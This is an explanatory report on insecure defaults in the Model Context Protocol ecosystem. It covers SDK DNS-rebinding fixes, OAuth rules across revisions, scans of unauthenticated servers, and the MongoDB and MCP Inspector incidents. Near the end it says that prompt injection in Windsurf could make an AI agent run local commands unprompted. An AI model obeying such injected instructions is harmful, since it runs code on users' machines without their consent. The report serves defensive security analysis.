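Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, recorded 37.3 million downloads of the TypeScript SDK (*@modelcontextprotocol/sdk*) in the month before early December 2025. That figure shows how widely the insecure default had spread, but it doesn't separate versions, so it can't be used to calculate a hazard rate for the months after the fix. Download counts by version wouldn't be enough either. Automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a project, so one busy project can outweigh hundreds of small ones. A server that someone installed once and never updated adds no further downloads, even if it runs every day.

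Developers also restrict which versions their projects will accept. In the Python SDK's *Releases*, the maintainers advised projects not ready for version 2 to add an upper limit that keeps them on version 1. That limit alone still allows the releases with the original vulnerability. A project that pinned an exact version before December 2025 will keep the old default until someone changes the pin.

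### Protection in the browser and in the server

Chrome's prompt came about five weeks before the TypeScript and Python fixes. From then on, Chrome users with an old local MCP server had protection even if the developer had abandoned the server. The browser also protects printers, routers and programs unrelated to MCP. An SDK fix reaches only servers that developers rebuild with the new version and, in some cases, reconfigure.

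The SDK fix works regardless of the user's browser. Desktop Firefox users with default settings did not get the browser protection until 21 July 2026, more than seven months after the SDK fixes, and Safari users still depended on the server for protection. A header check also protects people who click "Allow" too readily and those who open a malicious page inside an Android app.

The attack needs both a server without a check and a browser without a block. Suppose that 60% of local web-based servers lack a check and 25% of their users have a browser without a block. If the two are independent, multiplying the shares gives 15% of these users exposed, and halving either share would reduce this to 7.5%. A large browser maker can halve the browser share within months by changing its default, because most browsers update themselves, while halving the server share takes thousands of separate decisions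 by developers and users.

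## Authentication on remote MCP servers

A Host check stops malicious web pages from reaching a local server, but it doesn't identify who is calling a remote one. The insecure default for remote servers is to accept anonymous calls from anyone who finds the address.

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. Zhou and colleagues attribute this omission to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine. The omission matters less under stdio, because a program that a user starts already runs with that user's permissions.

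### A login under the March 2025 rules

In March 2025 Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Suppose a user wants a coding assistant to read their tasks from a project tracker, which runs a remote MCP server. The login goes as follows:

1. The assistant's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with error 401, which means that the client has to log in first.
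2. The client registers with the tracker. It sends its name and a redirect address, where the user's browser should go after the login, and receives a client ID.
3. The client makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the secret. It opens the tracker's login page in the user's browser and passes along the client ID, the redirect address and the hash.
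4. The user logs in and approves the access.
5. The tracker sends the browser to the redirect address with a temporary code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also send the original secret, which the tracker checks against the hash.
7. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the server checks the token before running a tool.

Step 2 is dynamic client registration. In traditional OAuth, developers register their app by hand on the website of each service it uses. That works when many apps use one large service such as GitHub, but the developer of an MCP client can't know every server its users will want. The March revision therefore recommended automatic registration.

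The secret in steps 3 and 6 is part of a technique called PKCE. A desktop program can't keep a permanent password secret, because anyone with a copy of the program can find it by inspecting the program. With PKCE, someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it without the secret. The March revision required all clients to use PKCE.

The specification had made OAuth available but not the default, and its rules applied only to servers whose developers wanted a login. Model Context Protocol's March 2025 text describes authorization as "OPTIONAL", and the June and November revisions kept that word. Web servers with authorization "SHOULD" follow the framework, which in standards language is a strong recommendation. A server with no login complied with the specification both before and after March 2025, although Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from that date.

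### Tokens for one server only

In the March text's example, the MCP server issued its own tokens. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol reclassified MCP servers as resource servers, which check tokens but leave the login to an authorization server. The two servers can still be hosted together. Parecki (2025), who helped write the rules, described the aim as compatibility with existing OAuth systems. In the tracker example, the refusal in step 1 now points the client to a short metadata document listing the authorization servers the tracker accepts.

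The June revision also limited where a token works. A user may connect the same assistant to several servers, and a malicious one that obtained the token for the tracker could read the user's tasks. Clients therefore have to name the intended server both when they open the login page and when they exchange the authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then record that name in the token as its audience, and Model Context Protocol requires each MCP server to reject tokens with a different audience. An MCP server also must not forward the client's token to another service, and has to get a separate token instead.

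This protection depends on the client, the authorization server and the MCP server. Clients must name the MCP server even if the authorization server ignores that information. When the authorization server does ignore it, the token has no audience for the MCP server to check.

### The replacement for dynamic registration

Dynamic registration soon caused problems for authorization servers. Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, describes databases that grew without limit as unknown clients registered themselves, some of them again at every login. Operators could delete old registrations, but they had no clear way to tell which were still in use, and deleting an active one might prevent a user from logging in.

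Registration also did little to establish a client's identity, because a client could register under any name. The November 2025 revision therefore made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred method. The client's developer publishes a small file on the web with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the file's address serves as the client ID. In step 2 of the example, the assistant now gives the tracker's authorization server this address instead of registering, and the server fetches the file and accepts only the redirect addresses listed there. Someone who copies the assistant's ID can't add their own website to the list. Operators can also restrict access to clients from domains they trust.

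Under the November revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients should use existing registration details if they have them, then a metadata document, and dynamic registration only as a fallback. Microsoft's VS Code editor supported the new metadata documents before the revision came out.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) acknowledges that the new method, like the old one, leaves desktop clients open to impersonation. These clients usually receive the authorization code at a localhost address, where another program on the same machine can pose as the client. The authorization server also has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger chose, which creates a risk of server-side request forgery unless the server checks the address first.

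The proposal was fully backward compatible, so existing dynamic registrations continued to work. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration but kept it available for compatibility.

### Authentication on 7,973 live servers

In a study published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how server owners had responded to these rules. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

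| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

These are shares of network addresses, so a company that runs the same service at ten addresses is counted ten times. The researchers looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers and discarded 387 as duplicates.

The study also examined a random selection of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't seem to hold sensitive data. But one gave access to a company's customer management system, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The owner had meant the server to be internal and had left out authentication by mistake. The study doesn't give the size of this selection, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the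 3,233 open servers were similarly dangerous.

### Flaws behind the login page

To test the OAuth logins, Zhou and colleagues needed servers that would register a client automatically. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the researchers could test 119 of those from start to finish. They dropped another 32 that advertised OAuth but didn't require authentication.

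Every one of the 119 had at least one confirmed flaw. The researchers counted 325 flaws in all, although their figures for the individual types add up to 335. Four types were especially common:

| Flaw | Servers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Login works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% |
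| Login doesn't properly check the redirect address against the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |

Each of the other five types affected 12 servers or fewer. Together, the two kinds of registration flaw affected 115 servers, or 96.6%.

After a login, the authorization code goes to the redirect address, so strangers who can register their own address can receive a user's code by tricking that user into approving access. PKCE doesn't prevent this if the attacker started the login, because the attacker then has the secret. It does protect codes from an ordinary client's login, but an attacker can leave it out if the server also accepts logins without PKCE. Servers that supported TLS 1.2 but still accepted SSL 3 had a similar problem.

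These percentages cover only OAuth servers that offered dynamic registration, and more than half of the OAuth servers didn't advertise it. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably more secure than the rest. Flawed OAuth is common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

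A flawed login is still usually better than none. Most of these attacks require a user to follow a malicious link and approve a login, while an open server will run its tools for anyone. However, a breach of an OAuth server may do more damage. Of the 119, 81 connected to another service, such as Notion, so a stolen login could also expose the user's account there.

The researchers think that many developers built only the parts of the framework that clients needed to connect. Dynamic registration is the easiest choice because ready-made OAuth software often includes it. The researchers recommend moving to metadata documents and restricting the redirect addresses that registration accepts. Adding metadata documents while leaving registration open to everyone would achieve little, since an attacker could still register the old way. Amazon's customers faced the same problem with instances that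 accepted both versions of the metadata service.

### Why Padilla found less OAuth

Padilla searched eleven sources, including software registries and directories of MCP servers, in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, and confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 414 that Padilla audited, 91.8% did not have OAuth. This percentage can't be compared directly with the 69.55% from Zhou and colleagues.

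A server without OAuth may still require a static token or an API key. In the discussion, Padilla sometimes describes the 91.8% as unauthenticated, but separately counts servers whose tools needed no credentials. In the 21 July run, these were 106 of 464 servers, or 22.8%.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed servers | 7,973 | 640 over four runs |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% of 414 audited |
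| No credentials required | 40.55% | 22.8% of 464 in one run |

Padilla's servers look worse by the first measure and better by the second. Even the second comparison is rough, because some of the static tokens Padilla found were empty or easy to guess and so provided little protection.

Padilla excluded servers that rejected the scanner, which probably explains much of the gap in OAuth between the two studies. Under MCP's rules, a server that requires OAuth refuses any request without a token, including a scanner's first message, so a correctly configured one would rarely have been among the 414. Zhou and colleagues recorded how servers handled authentication and found thousands with OAuth, but they also counted only servers that gave a valid MCP reply, so they may have missed some.

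Padilla found a document-processing server with a tool that would fetch any web address. A request for the cloud metadata service's address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and perhaps its credentials. The delay is weak evidence, because a request that never gets an answer can also hang for several seconds before it fails. Padilla retrieved no credentials, and enforcing IMDSv2 would probably have protected them. The developer fixed the flaw by limiting the tool to approved sites. A login requirement alone would have let fewer people exploit the flaw but would not have removed it.

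### No comparable earlier scan

Earlier surveys can't serve as the baseline for a trend. *The Agentic Trust Deficit*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, places one by the security company Knostic in the summer of 2025. Knostic found 1,862 exposed MCP servers and checked 119 by hand, a sample unrelated to the 119 servers in the later OAuth tests. All 119 listed their tools without authentication. But Knostic's software confirmed servers by completing the opening exchange without credentials, so it would have missed most servers that required a login. A server can also list its tools to anyone and still ask for credentials before running them.

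Knostic's 100% and the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues imply a half-life of about eight months for the open share, but that figure would mostly reflect the difference in methods. The dates are also uncertain. The CVE entry for the exposed customer records has a 2025 number, so at least some of the work behind the May 2026 study was probably done in 2025.

Two other scans give counts but no usable shares. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight reported roughly 1,000 exposed servers without authorization, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had only started looking for MCP on 24 April, so much of the increase must be servers that already existed but hadn't yet been found.

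Censys also recorded which revision of MCP each server used. The March 2025 revision accounted for 89.4% of services, and the two later revisions for 1.7%. These figures may reflect the revision that Censys's scanner proposed rather than the newest one each server supported. The client proposes a revision at the start of a connection, and a server normally uses it if it supports it. Censys described the March revision as the current one, so its scanner probably proposed that revision, and newer servers would have used it too.

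Of the services, 1,034 (8.3%) used the November 2024 revision. They presumably supported nothing newer, even though MCP had added its first authorization rules thirteen months earlier. They may still have had another kind of authentication, which the November 2024 revision allowed.

### New versions, new addresses and old settings

Fast turnover helps a better default spread only if the new servers aren't old ones redeployed. Padilla suggests that many of the 41.6% of servers that vanished within three days were temporary test deployments. Such a server can later return at a different address with the same code and still no login. A scan would count one departure and one arrival, although nobody had added a login.

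Servers can also move to a different host while keeping their names. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry, a catalogue where developers list their servers, as it stood in August 2026, when it had 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 (4.2%) had changed their remote address to a different host. The registry had no way to notify people who had already installed these servers, and it kept no record of changes to the servers' tools.

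The 8,900 servers with more than one published version made up 41% of the registry. Just over half of them had changed their description, software packages or address between versions, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Developers who release updates this frequently have many chances to adopt a safer SDK. The other 59% of servers had published only one version, but many were too new to need a second, since the registry's oldest records dated from September 2025.

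Kraishan found that servers whose description or destination had changed under the same identifiers had almost three times the odds of a serious weakness in their source code. The changes didn't necessarily cause the weaknesses, since developers who work in a hurry may produce more of both.

The most common serious weakness in the source code was unauthenticated network exposure, which Kraishan's scanner flagged in 9.57% of 14,353 servers. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 6.83%. This is far below the 40.55% from the internet scan, but the two measure different things. Kraishan's scanner looked for particular settings, such as code that disables authentication or makes a server listen on every network connection, so it can miss a remote server that has no login code. The registry also includes many servers for local use.

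Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, the older transport, 44.2% had at least one serious finding, compared with 12.3% of those with Streamable HTTP. Since MCP deprecated SSE in March 2025, this suggests that weaknesses persisted in older code, as they did in the oldest instances on Amazon's cloud.

But old code was a shrinking part of the registry. In November 2025 Parecki put the number of registered servers at 2,000. By the time of Kraishan's count nine months later, at least nine in ten entries must have been new. In the stock model, when a registry grows this fast, new developers' choices matter far more than repairs. If the November 2025 revision had required a login on remote servers, and developers had complied, the rule would have covered most of the registry's remote servers by August without anyone fixing an old one. Padilla recommends making OAuth the SDKs' default for web servers,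 so that developers who don't want it have to switch it off.

### Servers that should stay open

Some developers would have good reason to switch authentication off. In the Censys data, 69 services were named "weather", and most of the 411 financial trading services offered read-only information such as stock prices. A server whose tools can only return a weather forecast doesn't need a login any more than a public website does. It may still need usage limits, because its owner pays for the computing.

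An internet scan can't reliably distinguish a server left open on purpose from a customer database that someone left open by mistake, which makes it harder to calculate a half-life. Suppose the share of open servers falls from 40% to 30% in a year. The hazard formula gives a half-life of 2.4 years. But if 20% of all servers were open on purpose and stayed that way, the share that needed a login but lacked one fell from 20% to 10%, a half-life of one year. Flawed OAuth has the opposite effect and makes the half-life look too short. A server that adds a login with open registration is no longer counted as insecure, even though an attacker who deceives one of its users can still get in.

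## The July 2026 revision of MCP

MCP's maintainers made a breaking change on 28 July 2026, mainly to help large services handle more traffic, and tightened several login rules in the same revision. Unlike a safer default, a breaking change can affect a customer database server that is already online without a login, because its owner has to update the server or eventually lose newer clients.

The release candidate, a complete draft for testing, came out on 21 May. MCP's maintainers called the revision the largest since launch and gave developers of SDKs and clients ten weeks to try it on real workloads. The release on 28 July put little pressure on server owners, because a server that worked on 27 July still worked with the same clients a day later. By contrast, when Chrome changed its SameSite default, the browser treated every website's cookies differently whether or not the owner had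 prepared.

### One tool call before and after

Under the November 2025 revision, a client had to open a session before it could use a tool. Now it can call the tool immediately. The maintainers' example is a search for otters:

| Step | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client sends its name, capabilities and protocol version | Client calls "search" for otters and includes its name, capabilities and protocol version |
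| 2 | Server replies with a session identifier | Server replies with the results |
| 3 | Client calls "search" for otters and attaches the session identifier | |
| 4 | Server replies with the results | |

The table leaves out a short confirmation that the older client sends after step 2.

Sessions were awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. Either the load balancer had to send all of a client's requests to the copy that had opened its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. Any copy can answer the new kind of request. To keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, a server gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

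The revision also removed the stream that let servers send messages at any time, and clients can no longer resume an interrupted reply. A client built only for the November revision fails at its first message to a server that supports only the July one.

### Security effects of the scaling changes

Web requests must now include an Mcp-Method header, which gives the type of request, and tool calls must also include an Mcp-Name header, which gives the tool. A gateway, which filters traffic before it reaches the server, can use these headers to route or block a call without reading the rest of the message.

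Putting the tool name in a header creates a new risk, because a request could name a harmless tool there and a dangerous one in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject requests in which the two differ. Older revisions don't have this rule, so gateways that filter by header should refuse requests that use them. Otherwise, a caller could avoid the check by choosing an older revision that the server behind the gateway still supports.

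The redesign also makes it easier for servers to ask users for confirmation. Previously, a server that needed an answer during a call had to keep a connection open. Supabase's tools can delete data or create paid projects, but its server ran without sessions and so couldn't easily do this, according to its head of product in the Model Context Protocol release post. Now the server can reply that it needs more information, and the client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer. The revision also requires servers to ask questions only while they are handling a client's request, which earlier revisions recommended but didn't require.

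Broken connections are now harder to handle safely. If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the client must send the call again as a new request. But the server may already have created a paid project, and the new request could create another. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists retries and protection against such duplicates among the jobs that the revision moves out of the protocol, so server developers now have to handle them.

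### Tighter login rules

The official changelog lists the login changes under "Minor changes", but the migration notes in noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* describe them as more significant for anyone with a server on the internet.

One change defends against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server gets a client to send it a code or token that an honest one issued. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that MCP is especially exposed because a single host connects to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server that the client has only just discovered. An attacker only has to make the client attribute a reply to the wrong server, which doesn't require breaking any encryption.

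To prevent this, the client records which authorization server it expects a reply from. The authorization server can include its own identifier, called the issuer, in the reply. The client must compare the two before it exchanges the code for a token, and stop if they differ.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorization servers include the issuer in their replies. A client rejects a reply without an issuer only if the server it expected has advertised that it sends one. In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls the expected server and has no reason to advertise this. The check therefore works only if the honest server includes its issuer. The maintainers expect to make including the issuer mandatory in a future revision.

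The rule for PKCE, which ties a login code to the client that asked for it, is stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE. But a server can advertise PKCE without enforcing it, and weak enforcement was common among the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested.

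The revision also ties a client's registration details to the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, a client that reused its old details would send them to a server that didn't issue them. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to register again. Client ID Metadata Documents avoid the problem because the same ID works with any authorization server.

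| Change | Problem it addresses | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server includes its issuer in the reply | Mix-up attacks | SHOULD |
| Client checks the issuer if the reply includes one | Mix-up attacks | MUST |
| Client uses registration details only with the server that issued them | Credentials reaching the wrong server | MUST |
| Client states whether it is a web or native app when it registers dynamically | Rejected logins | MUST |
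| Clients and authorization servers support metadata documents | Impersonation and uncontrolled registration | SHOULD |
| Clients and authorization servers support dynamic registration | Compatibility with older systems | MAY |

The rule about web and native apps mostly fixes a compatibility problem. Some authorization servers treat a client as a web app by default and reject the localhost address that a desktop program uses to receive its login code. The rule could help security indirectly if it keeps frustrated developers from abandoning OAuth.

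Three further proposals clarify how clients request long-lived logins, how they add permissions and how they find an authorization server's details. None of the proposals requires a login on a server that previously worked without one.

### Authentication remains optional

Authorization is still "OPTIONAL" in the July text, and authentication on web servers is still only a recommendation.

A developer can therefore rewrite a server for the new revision and still leave it open to anyone who finds the address. The maintainers arguably missed an opportunity to change this, because developers who had to update their connection code anyway could have added a login at the same time. A universal requirement would also have covered servers that are open on purpose, but the maintainers could have made authentication the default and let developers opt out, much as Chrome let sites opt out of its default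 cookie restrictions with SameSite=None.

The breaking change may still make some servers safer in a way unrelated to sessions. A developer who updates an older local server to a new TypeScript or Python SDK to support the July revision will also get the SDK's default protection against DNS rebinding, provided the server uses the SDK's standard helpers.

### How old servers keep working

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls revisions up to November 2025 "legacy" and those from July 2026 "modern". Software that supports both is "dual-era". Whether a client and server can work together depends on what each supports:

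| Client supports | Legacy server | Dual-era server | Modern server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy only | Works | Works | Fails |
| Both | Works | Works | Works |
| Modern only | Fails | Works | Works |

A dual-era client first sends a web server a modern request. If the server replies with an error that only modern servers use, the client corrects the request or picks a version from the server's list. After any other relevant error, the client falls back to the old handshake and, if necessary, to SSE. So a client released in December 2026 can still use a server from November 2024.

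When the client and server run on the same machine, the client requests a list of the versions the server supports. A legacy server doesn't support this request, so the client falls back to the legacy protocol after an error or a timeout. The client can cache the result and skip the request next time.

SDKs can make the fallback automatic. The Ruby SDK's client negotiates the version by default, though developers can require the modern protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*. The PHP SDK's client also falls back to the November 2025 revision when it connects to an older server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. Developers who keep these settings won't pressure the operators of old servers to upgrade.

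Server developers also have a reason to support both the legacy and modern protocols. A legacy client can't switch to the modern protocol by itself, so a modern-only server loses all users who haven't updated. The specification recommends that such a server list its supported versions in the error it returns, since this may be the only explanation the user sees.

The July revision is therefore formally a breaking change, but a connection breaks only when one side has dropped the old protocol and the other hasn't added the new one. Supporting old and new versions together is also what kept SSL 3 available on web servers for years after nearly all browsers could use a better protocol. Supporting old MCP revisions also takes developers' time. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support "corrosive tech debt", according to Model Context Protocol.

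### The slow move away from SSE

MCP's earlier change of web transport shows how long an old method can last when clients and servers may support both it and its replacement. The maintainers deprecated SSE in March 2025 but set no date for removing it.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,401 working projects from six online markets, comprising 8,060 servers and 341 clients. By August 2025, only 95 of the clients (27.9%) supported Streamable HTTP. The researchers also found SSE in many clients, often alongside other transports, and blamed slow engineering work. The exact SSE count is uncertain because the paper's introduction and detailed analysis treat the transports differently. The introduction attributes stdio to 130 clients, while the analysis finds it in 339.

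If no client supported Streamable HTTP in March, the share without it fell from 100% to 72.1% in about five months. That is a hazard rate of 0.79 a year, or a half-life of between ten and eleven months. This is fast compared with the first years of Amazon's IMDSv2, but it measures only how quickly developers added the new transport, which they could do without removing SSE. Some of the clients without Streamable HTTP probably connected only to programs on the same machine and needed neither web transport.

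In Kraishan's registry data from August 2026, only 1.4% of servers declared SSE. The registry's records begin six months after SSE's deprecation, so most of its developers could have started with Streamable HTTP, and the low share doesn't show that owners had converted almost all the old servers.

The official sources give different answers on how long SSE will remain. According to the July release post, it is guaranteed another year. In Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), it becomes eligible for removal three months after the maintainers give final approval to their new deprecation policy. They chose the shorter period because developers had already had more than a year to move off SSE. The maintainers don't have to remove it on either date.

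### At least twelve months' notice

The maintainers wanted the deprecation policy because their earlier decisions had been inconsistent. They left SSE deprecated with no end date, but they removed batching, which let a client combine several messages in one request, without warning three months after adding it.

Roots, Sampling and Logging are the first core features to go through the new policy's full process, which usually requires at least twelve months before removal. Roots lets a client tell the server which folders to work in. Sampling lets a server ask the host's AI model to generate text, and Logging lets it send diagnostic messages to the client. All three still work and can't be removed before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Dynamic client registration has the same earliest removal date.

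Sampling is the most contentious of these. It let a server use the model the user had already set up, without its own contract with an AI company. The suggested replacement is for the server to contact an AI company directly, but noze points out that this shifts the cost to the server's developer.

Deprecation won't automatically lead to removal. The maintainers decide whether to remove a deprecated feature when they prepare a new revision, and can leave it deprecated for much longer. In May they said that removing Roots, Sampling or Logging would need a separate formal proposal, but the adopted policy doesn't require one.

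Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* also allows faster removal, with at least ninety days' notice, of features that present an active security risk. This applies only if there is a published advisory or evidence of real attacks, and the problem can't be mitigated without removing the feature. Many insecure defaults would not meet the second condition, because the owner can fix them by changing a setting. The exception better suits a flaw like POODLE, where SSL 3 itself was unsafe, than a server whose owner forgot to turn on authentication.

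The main SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers who use them. But if an SDK supports only the newest revision, a developer who updates rarely might go straight from a version without the warning to one without the feature. The maintainers want to prevent this with a separate rule on how long SDKs must support old revisions. They also have no shared usage data, so they rely on SDK developers' reports to judge whether hardly anyone still uses a feature.

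Future revisions may give owners even less reason to rebuild their servers. The maintainers wrote of the July revision's breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." They hope that developers who move to it can adopt later revisions without rewriting their connection code. That would make upgrades easier, but a future security rule would be less likely to arrive with a change that owners can't ignore.

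### Uptake since July

SDK developers adopted the July revision quickly. The Rust SDK supported it in beta on release day, and the Ruby SDK later joined the top support tier with full support, as Model Context Protocol announced. By 21 September, Quarkus, a framework for building Java applications, had also implemented the revision.

Client and server developers also had reasons to switch that were unrelated to security. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) found the new protocol much simpler to implement and built three MCP projects in the week of its release. According to the release post, migration would be harder for developers whose software depended on session identifiers.

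Large clients needed more time to adopt the revision. On release day, Anthropic was still adding support across its products (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Its directory listed more than 950 servers that millions of people used every day, so dropping the old protocol immediately would have been disruptive.

Usage figures from the autumn don't show how many servers changed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, and that the number more than doubled in August alone. But calls had nearly doubled every month on average over those seven months, so August was only slightly faster than the trend. OpenAI was also expanding access to connected tools at the time. The foundation doesn't break down the calls by protocol version, and some of the growth may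 have gone to servers that still used the old handshake.

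## Local tool servers and exposed agents

The July 2026 revision gave the owners of old MCP servers little reason to change them. An incident might give them one, but "incident" can mean a researcher disclosing a flaw, an attacker exploiting it, or a costly public breach like Capital One's. Two of the AI tools discussed here got safer defaults after disclosures, one of them within five days. The company behind MongoDB, an older database, took ten months to announce a similar change even though attackers were wiping its users' data.

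### The MongoDB ransom attacks

*MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* (Paganini, 2017) reports that older MongoDB versions did not require an administrator password by default. Paganini considered this bad practice but not necessarily a significant risk behind a company firewall, and much more dangerous on a rented cloud server. The security consultancy Kroll notes that older versions of MongoDB and similar databases often accepted connections from any address. Tripwire quotes the security researcher Victor Gevers as saying that the most vulnerable MongoDB databases were on Amazon's cloud.

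Gevers discovered the first attacks in December 2016. The attackers deleted the contents of open databases and left notes demanding payment for their return. John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, soon counted more than 1,800 affected databases. On 6 January 2017, Kerner (2017) reported more than 10,000 in *MongoDB Ransomware Impacts Over 10,000 Databases*, and NetSec.news' *Attacks on Misconfigured MongoDB Databases Soar* gives more than 32,000 victims by 11 January.

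These counts are rough because rival attackers were replacing each other's ransom notes (Krebs on Security, 2017), so the same database could be counted as a victim of several groups. For the same reason, almost none of the victims who paid got their data back.

A second wave followed in September 2017. Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* attributes 22,000 compromised servers to a single group, which looked for public databases with default settings. Some owners had still not secured their databases after the publicity in January.

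MongoDB's developers responded with new security features. On 8 November, 306 days after Kerner's report, the company's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, said that version 3.6 would listen only on localhost by default, according to The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). Owners would have to turn on connections from other machines.

Compatibility probably explains some of the delay. Many databases serve applications on other machines, and those applications can't connect if the database listens only on localhost. The new default protected people who installed version 3.6 without changing the setting, but not older databases that were already online.

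The victim counts can't be used to estimate a half-life for exposed databases, before or after version 3.6. The counts depend on how many attackers were active and how hard they searched, and an owner could restore a wiped database and leave it exposed.

### The fix for MCP Inspector

Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug MCP servers. It consists of a browser page and a proxy, which launches the server under test and passes messages between the server and the page. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't require authentication, so anyone who could reach it could make it launch commands. An attacker could use this flaw to take over the developer's machine, according to the security company Zealynx. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

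The disclosure timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March 2025, when the security company asked whom to contact about the flaw. The CVE entry appeared on 13 June and listed 0.14.1 as the first safe version, so the fix took at most 99 days from that request.

The proxy now rejects requests that lack a session token specific to the current launch of the program. Developers can still turn this check off, but the setting's name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* recommends checking for that setting as a sign that someone has disabled authentication on purpose.

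After Tenable demonstrated and reported the flaw, the maintainers changed the default rather than only adding a warning to the documentation. They could do this with little disruption because the page and the proxy come in the same package, so upgrading updates both. Zealynx describes the new version as compatible with all the documented uses. The MCP SDKs, by contrast, left their protection against DNS rebinding off for about five months to avoid breaking existing software.

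### The dispute over local command launch

The Inspector fix controls who can ask the proxy to launch a command, but it doesn't change how stdio works. To start a stdio server, a host reads a command from its settings and runs it on the user's machine, so anyone who can change those settings can choose what the machine runs.

Four researchers at OX Security examined this mechanism from November 2025 to April 2026 and filed more than 30 disclosure reports, according to Dumbris (2026) in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* explains that in some AI frameworks, strangers could supply the command through a web page with no login. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the AI model reads) could cause a command to run without any action by the user. The researchers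 also ran commands on six live services.

OX considers this a design flaw in MCP, because developers who build on the official SDKs inherit the danger without knowing it. It wants the SDKs either to accept only commands from an approved list or to launch only commands declared in advance in a manifest file. Either change would reach new projects through the SDK, whereas repairing products one by one is slow. OX's table lists ten affected products. Developers had patched three, six were listed only as "Reported", and one was listed as "Warning". The slow spread of DNS rebinding protection supports OX's point that many developers won't add a safeguard themselves.

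According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". It considered the way stdio runs commands a secure default and held developers responsible for checking any input they passed to stdio.

There is a good case that the way stdio runs local programs is not a flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A local server may have the same powers on the machine as the client, so once someone starts a malicious server, it can run any code and the SDK can't protect the user. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO compared stdio to git clone and npm install, which developers routinely use to fetch other people's software. ARMO saw no greater danger in stdio and thought OX had mistaken normal operating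 system behaviour for a flaw in MCP. An application that lets strangers choose which program to start would be unsafe with any library.

OX's findings also show the limits of its proposed fixes. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and the researchers bypassed it by passing unexpected arguments to an approved command. A manifest is only as trustworthy as its source, and nine of the eleven MCP registries OX tested accepted its malicious test entry. Still, a restriction in the SDK would have blocked the crudest cases, where a web form could supply any command. Developers who needed unrestricted launching could have turned it on explicitly, as they can with Inspector's opt-out.

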